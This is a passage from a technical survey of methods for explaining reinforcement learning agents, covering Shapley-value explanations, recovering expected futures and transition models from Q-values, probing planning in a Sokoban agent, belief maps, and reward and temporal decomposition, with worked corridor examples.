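Three tests on two games show that a convincing claim based on a map can fail a simple check, but they can't establish how often such claims are wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. In Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the maps suggested that the agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so the team looked at the rewards and found that being caught carried no penalty.

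Explanations in words carry the same risk. Milani and colleagues warn about systems that learn from human examples to produce plausible reasons for an agent's actions. Such reasons may increase people's trust without having any connection to how the agent decides.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues argue that an explanation should first specify what it explains, and they distinguish three targets:

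- *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes a particular action.
- The *outcome* is the result of its behaviour, which they measure as the true expected return.
- A *prediction* is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

A learned Q-value is a prediction, so the Shapley values for the ticket and the lamp explain that prediction. They don't measure how much the agent would lose if it couldn't see the lamp.

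Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs giving the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction reads "right, 10 miles", and the sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles". Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination adds 10, so without discounting the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally long route. Turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the run with a return of −1.

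To calculate Shapley values, one has to decide what the car does when part of a sign is hidden. Beechey and colleagues average its behaviour over all the states it visits that match the visible part. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction. With both hidden, the car turns each way half the time. The contributions are then:

| What is explained | First junction: direction | First junction: distance | Second junction: direction | Second junction: distance |
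|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects the turn but not the return, because both routes are equally long. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would leave the map half the time, so its average return would be 4 instead of 9. The two features share this difference of 5. The predictions are relative to 8.5, the average over the two junctions, so features that identify the first junction lower the estimate and features that identify the second raise it.

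The results depend on the assumption about hidden features. If the car ignored distances and turned at random whenever the direction was hidden, the direction would get all 5 points at the second junction and the distance would get none.

### Why earlier Shapley methods don't explain outcomes

According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier studies applied Shapley values either to the value function, which explains predictions, or to the policy, which explains behaviour, but neither explains outcomes. To explain outcomes, they hide features from the agent in one state, let it act on the remaining features, and work out the return it would then get. The agent still sees every feature in all other states.

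Tic-tac-toe shows the difference between explaining a prediction of the expected return and explaining the outcome. When both players are perfect, every game is a draw, so the expected return is 0 in every state. Explaining this prediction gives all nine squares a contribution of 0, even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Explaining the outcome gives the largest contributions to those two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

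A feature can help the agent while lowering the prediction. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA. This clue helps the agent avoid wasting a guess on AA or BB, but it lowers the prediction because the agent would have been better off learning that neither letter was correct, which would have left only BB.

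The original corridor gives a similar result. Its only feature is the agent's location. If the agent always goes on, the state values at A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10, which average 9.03. Being at A therefore contributes −0.93 to the prediction, because B and C are closer to the reward. It contributes 0 to the outcome, because the agent would go on at A even if it didn't know its location.

Outcome explanations connect a present feature to what happens afterwards, but they express the result as one number. A reader can't tell from the 2.5 points for the direction at the second junction that the danger was leaving the map. Beechey and colleagues say their framework could also cover outcomes such as the next state, but they work it out only for the expected return.

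Outcome explanations also take a lot of computation. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets of known features, and Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that each set requires a separate calculation of the return for every state to be explained. A 4 by 4 version of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states would need about 11 billion calculations. Their method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate the results for all states and feature sets together.

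Even exact Shapley values are easy to misread because they measure statistical contributions, not causes. In an earlier paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's two map coordinates and still found a way to interpret them. They later explained that they had considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

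## Can the expected future be recovered from a trained agent?

Saliency maps and Shapley values explain the Q-values of the present state but leave out every later state. Someone studying a trained agent often also has the full table of Q-values, the rewards, a simulator, or the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes between input and output). How much of the expected future they can recover depends on which of these they have.

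### Two futures with the same value

Yau and colleagues give a general reason for doubt. Their Theorem 1 states that if an MDP has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can recover the agent's expected future from its values. The proof is a small example without discounting, in which the agent starts at $s_0$:

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
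| $s_0$ | up | 0 | the agent is at $s_1$ |
| $s_0$ | down | 0 | the agent is at $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | up | 2 | the run ends |
| $s_1$ | down | 1 | the run ends |
| $s_2$ | up | 1 | the run ends |
| $s_2$ | down | 2 | the run ends |

Going up twice and going down twice both return 2, so the value of $s_0$ is 2 either way, and nobody can tell from it which route the agent takes. The same ambiguity appeared in an experiment with Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. In one state, the two best actions led to different but equally good routes.

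The proof considers a single value, but an analyst with the whole table can predict more. With a map of the environment as well, they can follow the highest-valued action from state to state and predict everything except the choice at $s_0$. There may be nothing to discover about that choice, because the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Without a map, the analyst also can't tell whether "up" leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$, because both states have a value of 2.

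An analyst can't tell which action the agent will take when the actions' values tie, or which state an action leads to when the states' values tie. Either kind of tie can occur without the other. In the corridor with gamma at about 0.707, "take" and "go on" are both worth 5 at A, so there are two optimal policies. But the analyst can still work out where going on leads, because the states have different values (5 at A, 7.07 at B and 10 at C).

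### Working out the next state

If nothing is random, the Bellman equation for an action that leads to $s'$ is $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. Rearranging it gives the value of the next state:

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, uses this to identify the next state itself, by looking for the state with that value. With gamma at 0.9, it works for every action in the corridor:

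| State and action | Q-value | Reward | Value of next state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, take | 5 | 5 | 0 | end |
| A, go on | 8.1 | 0 | 9 | B |
| B, go on | 9 | 0 | 10 | C |
| B, quit | 0 | 0 | 0 | end |
| C, go on | 10 | 10 | 0 | end |

Following the best action from A then gives the whole expected future, which is B, C and the reward of 10. The analyst has to know the rewards and gamma because the formula uses both.

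Learned values contain errors, and the method tolerates only small ones. Adamczyk proves that if any two state values differ by more than $\delta$, the method finds every next state correctly as long as all errors are below

$$\frac{\delta}{2 + 2/\gamma}$$

The closest values in the corridor are 8.1 and 9, so the analyst can identify the next state correctly if all errors are below about 0.21. Errors of 0.25 can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the estimates for going on are 8.35 at A, 8.75 at B and 9.75 at C. The calculated value of the state after A is then $8.35/0.9 \approx 9.28$, which is closer to 9.75 than to 8.75, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that going on from A leads straight to C. In a long corridor with gamma at 0.99, neighbouring states differ in value by only 1%, so errors must stay below about a quarter of 1% of the value.

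The method also assumes that training has finished. After three passes of Q-learning starting from zero, the estimated Q-values for going on were 1.01 at A, 4.5 at B and 8.75 at C. Dividing 1.01 by 0.9 gives about 1.13, which is closest to the value of A, so the method would wrongly indicate that going on from A leaves the agent at A.

Ties are common in practice. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give the example of a maze with a reward only at the goal. The value of each state depends only on its distance from the goal, so the Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer but not which of several equally distant states it leads to. They also prove that if each state's reward were drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of a tie would be zero in any finite deterministic MDP. A designer can therefore remove ties by adding a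 little random noise to the rewards before training, provided the agent learns the values accurately enough to preserve the small differences.

When candidate next states are already tied, Adamczyk suggests ruling out those that are too far from the present state to reach in one step. Another option is to compare Q-values from several tasks in the same environment, since the true next state must fit all of them.

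### When outcomes are random

Randomness is a harder problem than ties. When the next state is random, the rearranged equation gives only the average value of the possible next states. For example, a Q-value of 8.1 for going on from A implies an average of 9, which fits either a certain move to B or a 90% chance of reaching C and a 10% chance that the run ends. We can't tell which is true from the Q-value, even though all the state values differ.

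Extra knowledge about the environment can settle the question. On the slippery floor, going on from A is worth about 7.90, so the average next value is $7.90/0.9 \approx 8.78$. If the analyst knows that the agent can only reach B, worth 9, or stay at A, worth 7.90, the probability of success is

$$\frac{8.78 - 7.90}{9 - 7.90} = 0.8$$

which is correct. With a third possible outcome, one average would no longer be enough.

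Models of an environment are *value equivalent* if they agree on a given set of policies and value functions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that adding policies or value functions to the set narrows the range of models that fit.

Yau and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that no method can recover the expected future from Q-values alone in every MDP. Yau and colleagues use it to reject predicting one agent's future from the behaviour of other agents with similar Q-values. The theorem doesn't rule out recovery in a particular environment where the rewards are known, nothing is random and no values tie, or recovery by methods that use more than the Q-values.

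### Running the policy forward

The most direct of these methods is to simulate what the agent will do. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from the present state, apply the agent's chosen action to a model of the environment, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. If no model is available, they propose training one separately from the agent. Classifiers then translate each simulated state into terms a user can understand, such as "next to a trap".

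The method also covers questions about alternatives. In one example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions in the question, simulates the resulting policy, and reports the consequences that differ. The 82 participants in a pilot survey tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action.

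When outcomes are random, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step. The resulting path can still be unlikely. If the most probable outcome has a probability of 0.6 at each of five steps, the path occurs in only about 8% of runs. The path also leaves out rare disasters, even if they have a large effect on the Q-value. They mention the alternative of keeping all the branches with their probabilities, which is more complete but harder to present.

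A perfect simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Suppose someone locks the way from B to C after training. A simulation shows the agent going on from A and getting stuck at B. This prediction is correct but doesn't explain why the agent goes on. It goes on because it learned its Q-value of 8.1 while the way was still open.

Yau and colleagues list several causes of such mismatches besides a change in the environment. In a random environment, a single run can differ from the average that the Q-value estimates. The learning method may be biased, as Q-learning is. A replay buffer may contain an unrepresentative sample of experience.

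In one blackjack example, an agent trained on a small, fixed replay buffer stopped drawing cards too early. A record of its expectations, collected during training, showed that it greatly overestimated the risk of going over 21. A simulation would show the early stopping but not the mistaken expectation, because it deals cards with the true odds.

In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cause was different. The same starting position always led to the same simulated run. But the agent received only rounded positions and speeds, so its expectations covered the many futures that could follow from one rounded state.

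A simulation is therefore the better way to predict behaviour, but finding out why an agent behaves badly also requires knowing what it learned to expect.

### Why many goals reveal more than one

The discounted occupancies can't be recovered from a Q-value for one set of rewards, but Q-values for other rewards can reveal them. Suppose an agent keeps the policy of always going on and also learns Q-values for a second task, which gives a reward of 1 for going on at C and 0 for everything else. In that task, the Q-value of going on from A is 0.81, which equals the discounted occupancy of going on at C. Five such tasks, one for each state-action pair in the corridor, would give the full list of occupancies.

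More complicated rewards also work. For a fixed policy, any five sets of rewards are enough if none is a weighted sum of the others, because they give five independent equations for the five unknown occupancies.

Agents with several goals usually have a different policy for each, so their Q-values describe different futures. What stays the same is the environment. Letcher and colleagues use this to recover the transition probabilities. In their setting, the reward depends on the state the agent reaches, and each goal $g$ gives one equation for an action:

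$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\,\big]$$

Only the probabilities are unknown, so each extra goal can rule out more possibilities. For example, a goal of reaching B would distinguish the two explanations for the average of 9. For this goal, the Q-value of going on from A is 1 if that action always leads to B, and 0 if it leads to C or to the end.

The number of goals needed depends on how random the environment is:

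- If nothing is random, one goal is enough for almost every choice of rewards.
- If each action has at most $N$ possible outcomes and the analyst knows which they are, $N-1$ goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards. If the analyst doesn't know them, $2N-1$ are enough.
- If an action might lead anywhere, the general guarantee needs as many goals as there are states.

Letcher and colleagues also asked whether an analyst could recover the transition probabilities from a single goal, given its Q-values for every policy and discount factor. In general, the analyst can't. For any number of states four or more, they construct MDPs in which several sets of transition probabilities fit all of these Q-values.

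*P-learning* solves the equations by keeping the Q-values fixed and adjusting a model of the environment until the Bellman equation holds. Q-learning instead adjusts the values to fit the environment. If there are too few goals, the model P-learning produces depends partly on the one it starts from.

In tests on agents trained with PQN, P-learning recovered an almost perfect model from one goal in a grid of four rooms. Four goals were enough with random wind, and 20 were enough with random teleporting.

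Another test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints, and an agent with only four goals, all fingertip positions. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. That error could be low partly because the arm moves so little in one step. As stronger evidence, policies trained entirely inside the extracted model performed almost optimally on three new goals, including one that required a particular joint speed.

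We can simulate the agent's future by combining the extracted model with the agent's policy. Unlike an ordinary simulation, this simulation takes its dynamics from the agent's Q-values. If someone locked the way to C after training, the way would still be open in the extracted model, because the Q-values still reflect an open way.

However, the method needs the rewards and policy for every goal. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested it on very large finite environments, and their theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state. A standard DQN agent learns one game with one set of rewards, so an analyst has only one equation per action.

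### What behaviour alone reveals

An agent's choices can reveal what it has learned about its environment, even without Q-values. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many different goals. In the paper, a *world model* is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an agent on a slippery floor can return to A after every attempt to go on, and is told: "Try 100 times. Before you start, choose whether to aim for at most $k$ successes or for more than $k$." If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, an ideal agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 79 or less and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 80 or more. An analyst can vary $k$, use the agent's first action to find where its choice switches, and estimate the probability as about 80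 in 100.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change.
- The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's choices are deterministic and depend on the goal it receives.
- For every goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals, where $n$ is more than 1, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

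If $p$ is a true transition probability and $\hat{p}$ is the analyst's estimate, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.8 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best success rate, the error is at most 0.06 when $n$ is 101 and 0.02 when $n$ is 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough sequences. However, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

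They also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the last condition. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

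These theorems don't apply to a DQN agent trained on one game, because it doesn't take instructions. For agents that meet the conditions, the proof shows that their policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agents use a model to make decisions. The standard theorem also recovers the true environment, not the agent's expectations, which may be mistaken. To recover those expectations, one has to assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model.

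### Reading a plan from a network's activations

A network's activations may contain information that its outputs don't. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

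The agent has no explicit model of the game and learned from 250 million steps of play. Bush and colleagues trained it with a set-up similar to that of the team that designed its architecture. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, who closely followed the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), give the training method as IMPALA, an *actor-critic* method. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state value, so it isn't a Q-network. Training uses the value estimate to improve the probabilities. The network also has an internal memory, which it updates three times before each move.

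Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the visible board, which shows that the network had already computed much of its future route and that the probes weren't just solving the puzzle themselves.

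A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the activations to represent the long route as the plan. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size based on untrained probes:

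| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: control | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, its decoded plan also improved, matching its later moves more and more closely. During training, the agent began to solve extra levels after such a wait at about the same time as it began to represent its future moves.

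Taufeeque and colleagues found similar representations on harder levels, where their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction altered the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, since some pushes would have made the level unsolvable. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7% of cases, far less often than in the specially built levels.

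The two teams differ on how the network forms its plan. Bush and colleagues described a search that extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and drops paths that don't work. Taufeeque and colleagues agreed that the plan controls behaviour but found no sign that the network assigns a value to each of several plans and picks the best. They had low confidence in this finding.

Later work on the mechanism supports much of the first description. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that some parts of the network's memory, which they call *path channels*, each represent movement in one direction. If the channel for "right" is active at a square, a box there will move right. Small sets of weights extend an active path to the next square in the same direction or around a corner. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal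 travels back along it and erases its last steps, so another path can take over.

The team tested whether these channels hold the plan by erasing the channels' memory of earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the channels they had classified as unrelated to paths. There were more path channels than others, but erasing only as many path channels as there were others still caused a drop of 41.3%. The team found the same kind of structure in four other networks trained from different starting points.

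The weights that extend a path encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a transition model learned during training. The agent is model-free only in the sense that its designers didn't build in a model.

### TD errors inside a language model

Signals like those in Q-learning can also appear in a network that learned only to predict text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a game in which it chose left or right twice and only the second choice earned a reward. Over 30 rounds within one prompt, the model often learned the best choices. Q-learning described its behaviour better than a version with gamma set to 0.

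The researchers examined the model's activations with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the TD errors of a Q-learning agent fitted to the model's choices. Switching that feature off made the model play worse, while switching off an unrelated feature didn't make its behaviour less like Q-learning.

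A TD error is still a single number and doesn't identify a future state. Another of their experiments comes closer to recovering the expected future. The model read a sequence of moves between 15 linked locations, without any rewards, and some of its features closely tracked state occupancies, the discounted number of future visits to each location.

### What this means for Q-networks

The Sokoban results show that training without a built-in model can produce a detailed plan that researchers can read and edit. Probes are not limited to actor-critic agents, so the same tests could work on a Q-network. Researchers would need to test each network and task separately to find out whether the network contains such a plan.

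A standard DQN may well differ from the Sokoban network, which carries its memory from one step to the next and can refine a plan over time. The DQN has five layers and starts again with each new set of images. Memory may not be essential, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network. The task probably matters too, because Sokoban is hard to solve without working out a route, while a Q-network might play Pong well by associating each arrangement of ball and paddle with a value. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

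A failed linear probe wouldn't show that the expected future is absent from the network, which could store it in a form the probe can't read. A successful probe might predict the agent's behaviour accurately without recovering the future on which its Q-values are based, because researchers train probes on what the agent goes on to do. For example, if a Q-learning agent quits at B half the time, a probe at A could at best predict that the agent reaches C in half of its runs, but its Q-value of 8.1 is calculated as if it always reaches C.

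## What must an agent learn in addition to make its expected future visible?

Simulations and probes show what an agent goes on to do, which may differ from the expected future that its Q-values are based on. The agent can record that expected future during training, using updates that mirror its Q-value updates.

The methods for doing this all split the same sum. Let $x$ stand for a state-action pair with reward $r(x)$, and let $P(x_t = x \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is at $x$ after $t$ steps. Then

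$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{t} \sum_x \gamma^t\, P(x_t = x \mid s,a)\, r(x)$$

An ordinary Q-learner stores only the total. An agent can also keep subtotals for each state, each kind of reward or each time step. Suppose the 5 in the corridor consists of coins and the 10 is treasure. The value of going on at A then splits in these ways:

| Split by | Subtotals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State | A: 0, B: 0, C: 8.1 | when the agent gets there |
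| Kind of reward | coins: 0, treasure: 8.1 | where and when |
| Time | now: 0, after one step: 0, after two steps: 8.1 | where, and what kind |

### Counting future visits

The oldest of these methods records visits instead of rewards. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the *successor representation*, a table $M(s,x)$ that gives the discounted number of future visits to state $x$ for an agent now in state $s$. An agent with a fixed policy can learn it by TD learning:

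$$M(s_t,x) \leftarrow M(s_t,x) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbb{1}[s_t = x] + \gamma M(s_{t+1},x) - M(s_t,x)\,\big]$$

This is TD(0) with the reward replaced by 1 when the agent is in $x$ and 0 otherwise. The agent performs this update for every $x$ at every step. If it always continues along the corridor, the row for A converges to the occupancies 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

Dayan aimed for better generalisation, not explanation. States should have similar representations if similar states follow them, and Dayan illustrated this idea with a navigation task.

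Keeping visits and rewards apart also helps when rewards change. If the reward at C drops from 10 to 4, the agent can multiply 0.81 by 4 to get the new value, 3.24, at once. But the visits still depend on the old policy. Suppose instead that the reward at C stayed at 10 and the reward for quitting at B became 20. Going on at A and then quitting at B would be worth 18, but the table would still give 8.1 for going on at A, because the old policy never quits.

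### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues adapted this idea to explain Q-learning. Their *belief map* $H(s,a)$ has an entry for every state-action pair, giving its discounted occupancy after the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the corresponding map:

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbb{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},m) - H(s_t,a_t)\,], \qquad m = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

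Here $\mathbb{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a map with 1 at the current pair and 0 everywhere else. The action $m$ is the one whose value Q-learning uses in its target, so the map and the Q-value describe the same future.

The next table shows the map for "go on" at A during the six passes through the corridor, with a step size of 0.5 and every estimate starting at 0. The calculation breaks ties at B in favor of "go on". The entries for "take" and "quit" stay at 0.

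| Passes | A, go on | B, go on | C, go on | Map times rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 5.32 |
| True value | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

The last column matches the Q-values the agent had learned by then. The map also shows that the value is so low after three passes because the agent's estimate of its visits to C is only an eighth of the true figure. The Q-value of 1.01 alone could equally mean that C has a small reward.

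### Why the map and the Q-value agree

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this match holds after every update. Let $H \cdot R$ be the sum of a map's entries, each multiplied by its reward. At the start, every map and every Q-value is zero, so they match. Now suppose they all match before an update. The updated map then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
H_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) \cdot R &= (1-\alpha)\,H(s_t,a_t)\cdot R + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma H(s_{t+1},m)\cdot R\,] \\
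&= (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1},m)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Since $m$ has the highest Q-value in the next state, the last line is the Q-learning update. The new map therefore matches the new Q-value, and nothing else has changed. (One line of the published proof omits $\gamma$, but the argument works once $\gamma$ is restored.) Yau and colleagues give similar proofs for Monte Carlo learning and double Q-learning.

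The first of the proof's two main conditions is that the maps and the Q-values start at zero. If the Q-values started at 100, maps full of zeros wouldn't match them. With a random start, the match can fail at first, although the maps still converge to the true visits.

The second is that the state and action fix the reward. If C gave a reward of 20 or 0 at random, one lucky run would move the Q-value towards 20, while the map multiplied by the average reward would move towards 10. Adding states can solve this problem. In blackjack, the result depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing, each with a fixed reward.

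The map can match the Q-value and still be inaccurate. After three passes through the corridor, both are far too low. This is useful for finding out what an agent has learned, because the map contains the same mistakes as the Q-value.

### Blackjack and taxi

In Yau and colleagues' simplified blackjack, the player can only "hit" (draw a card) or "stick" (stop). When a well-trained agent holds 10 and the dealer shows 7, its map for hitting indicates that it expects to keep drawing until it has a high total. The map peaks at 20 because every face card counts as 10.

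The maps were more useful for the agent with the small, fixed replay buffer, which overestimated its risk of going bust. The mistake was visible even in its map for hitting with a total of 7. No single card can take a player from 7 to over 21, so the extra risk must come from cards the agent expects to draw later.

In Taxi, the maps at the start of a trip show several possible routes on top of each other, including the way to the passenger and the way back. As the taxi moves, these narrow to a single shortest path.

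Maps can also provide *contrastive explanations*, which show why an agent chose one action instead of another. Subtracting one action's map from another's leaves only the visits that differ. In one Taxi state, this showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in place.

### Maps for larger problems

Belief maps need far more storage than Q-values. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so a tabular agent stores 3,000 Q-values but 9 million map entries. For Cartpole, Yau and colleagues used a Q-network with 2 outputs and a separate map network with 648 outputs.

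The proof doesn't cover neural networks. They start with random parameters, so their initial outputs don't match. The induction step also fails, because updating one state-action pair changes the outputs for other pairs, and does so differently in each network. Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

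Multiplying the map by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value is a partial check. A mismatch means there is an error somewhere, but the two numbers can agree despite an error, because very different futures can have the same value.

Grouping states reduces how much more the agent must learn. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, by Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, describes a method in which the user divides possible next states into groups and an extra network, or critic, is trained for each group. Each critic learns only from transitions into its own group, and its targets use the original agent's Q-values.

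On the slippery floor, one critic for going on at A would learn a value of 8.1 for reaching B, and another would learn 7.11 for slipping. Weighting these values by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the Q-value of 7.90. This method works on an agent that has already finished training if its stored experience is available. However, it separates only the outcomes of the next transition, and each critic still combines all later consequences into one number.

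### Splitting by kind of reward

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as a bonus for reaching a goal and a penalty for using fuel. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give each part $c$ its own Q-value:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q_c(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t,c} + \gamma Q_c(s_{t+1},m) - Q_c(s_t,a_t)\,], \qquad m = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

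The agent chooses the action with the highest total value, and every part uses the same next action $m$. In an earlier method, HRA, each part instead uses the action with the highest value for that part alone. At A in the corridor, the value for coins would then be based on taking the 5, and the value for treasure on going on. The two values would add up to 13.1, although no run can collect both rewards.

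This fault appeared in a small grid with gold, a monster, cliffs and treasure. The HRA agent stayed directly below a treasure worth 15, walking into a wall until the run ended. The cause was visible in its separate Q-values. Taking the treasure would end the run, but the Q-values for gold were calculated as if the agent could still collect the gold after any other move.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when Q-values are stored in a table, their update converges to the correct parts of the Q-values for an optimal policy, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The standard proof doesn't apply directly because the update for a single part may not be a contraction early in training, but they show that it becomes one after a finite number of updates. A version based on SARSA also learns parts that are consistent with each other, but these parts describe the exploring policy rather than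 the greedy one.

With many kinds of reward, a full comparison of two actions can be hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which includes the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing a spacecraft's left engine is better than doing nothing by 6 for landing safely and by 3 for the craft's angle, but worse by 4 for fuel and by 1 for speed. The disadvantages total 5, so the advantage of 6 for landing safely is enough to explain the choice. The explanation also includes enough of the disadvantages to show why every chosen advantage is needed.

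This split needs only one extra number per kind of reward. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, there were eight kinds. But the split is only as informative as its categories. If the corridor's only reward is "treasure", the split gives 8.1 for treasure, which adds no information beyond the Q-value.

### Splitting by time

Towers and colleagues illustrate the need for a split by time with a drone that can fly up or down. Flying down collects four coins worth 1 each, after one, two, three and four steps. Flying up leads to a chest worth 4 after four steps. With gamma at 0.95, the values are

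$$\begin{aligned}
\text{down:} \quad & 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52 \\
\text{up:} \quad & 4 \times 0.95^4 = 3.26
\end{aligned}$$

The undiscounted rewards total 4 either way, so the drone prefers to fly down only because some of them come sooner. The Q-values of 3.52 and 3.26 alone don't show this.

Their method, *temporal reward decomposition*, replaces each Q-value with a list. The entries $q_0$ to $q_{N-1}$ estimate the discounted rewards for the next $N$ steps, and $q_N$ estimates the sum of all later ones. Adding up the list gives the Q-value, which the agent uses to choose actions as before. If $m$ is the best next action, the targets are

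$$\begin{aligned}
y_0 &= r_t \\
y_i &= \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s_{t+1},m) \qquad \text{for } 1 \le i \le N-1 \\
y_N &= \gamma\,[\,q_{N-1}(s_{t+1},m) + q_N(s_{t+1},m)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

and the loss is the sum of $(y_i - q_i(s_t,a_t))^2$ over all entries. The list shifts by one place because a reward that is one step away from B is two steps away from A. With $N = 3$, the correct list for going on at B is $(0, 9, 0, 0)$. Shifting it and multiplying by 0.9 gives $(0, 0, 8.1, 0)$ for going on at A.

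The targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target, but Towers and colleagues found that training on the sum alone doesn't produce the right list. This makes sense because $(8.1, 0, 0, 0)$ has the same sum as $(0, 0, 8.1, 0)$.

They didn't train their Atari agents from scratch. Instead, they took trained DQN agents as teachers and trained new agents to output the lists. These are the scores from one training run per game, with $N = 25$:

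| Game | Original agent | Agent with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
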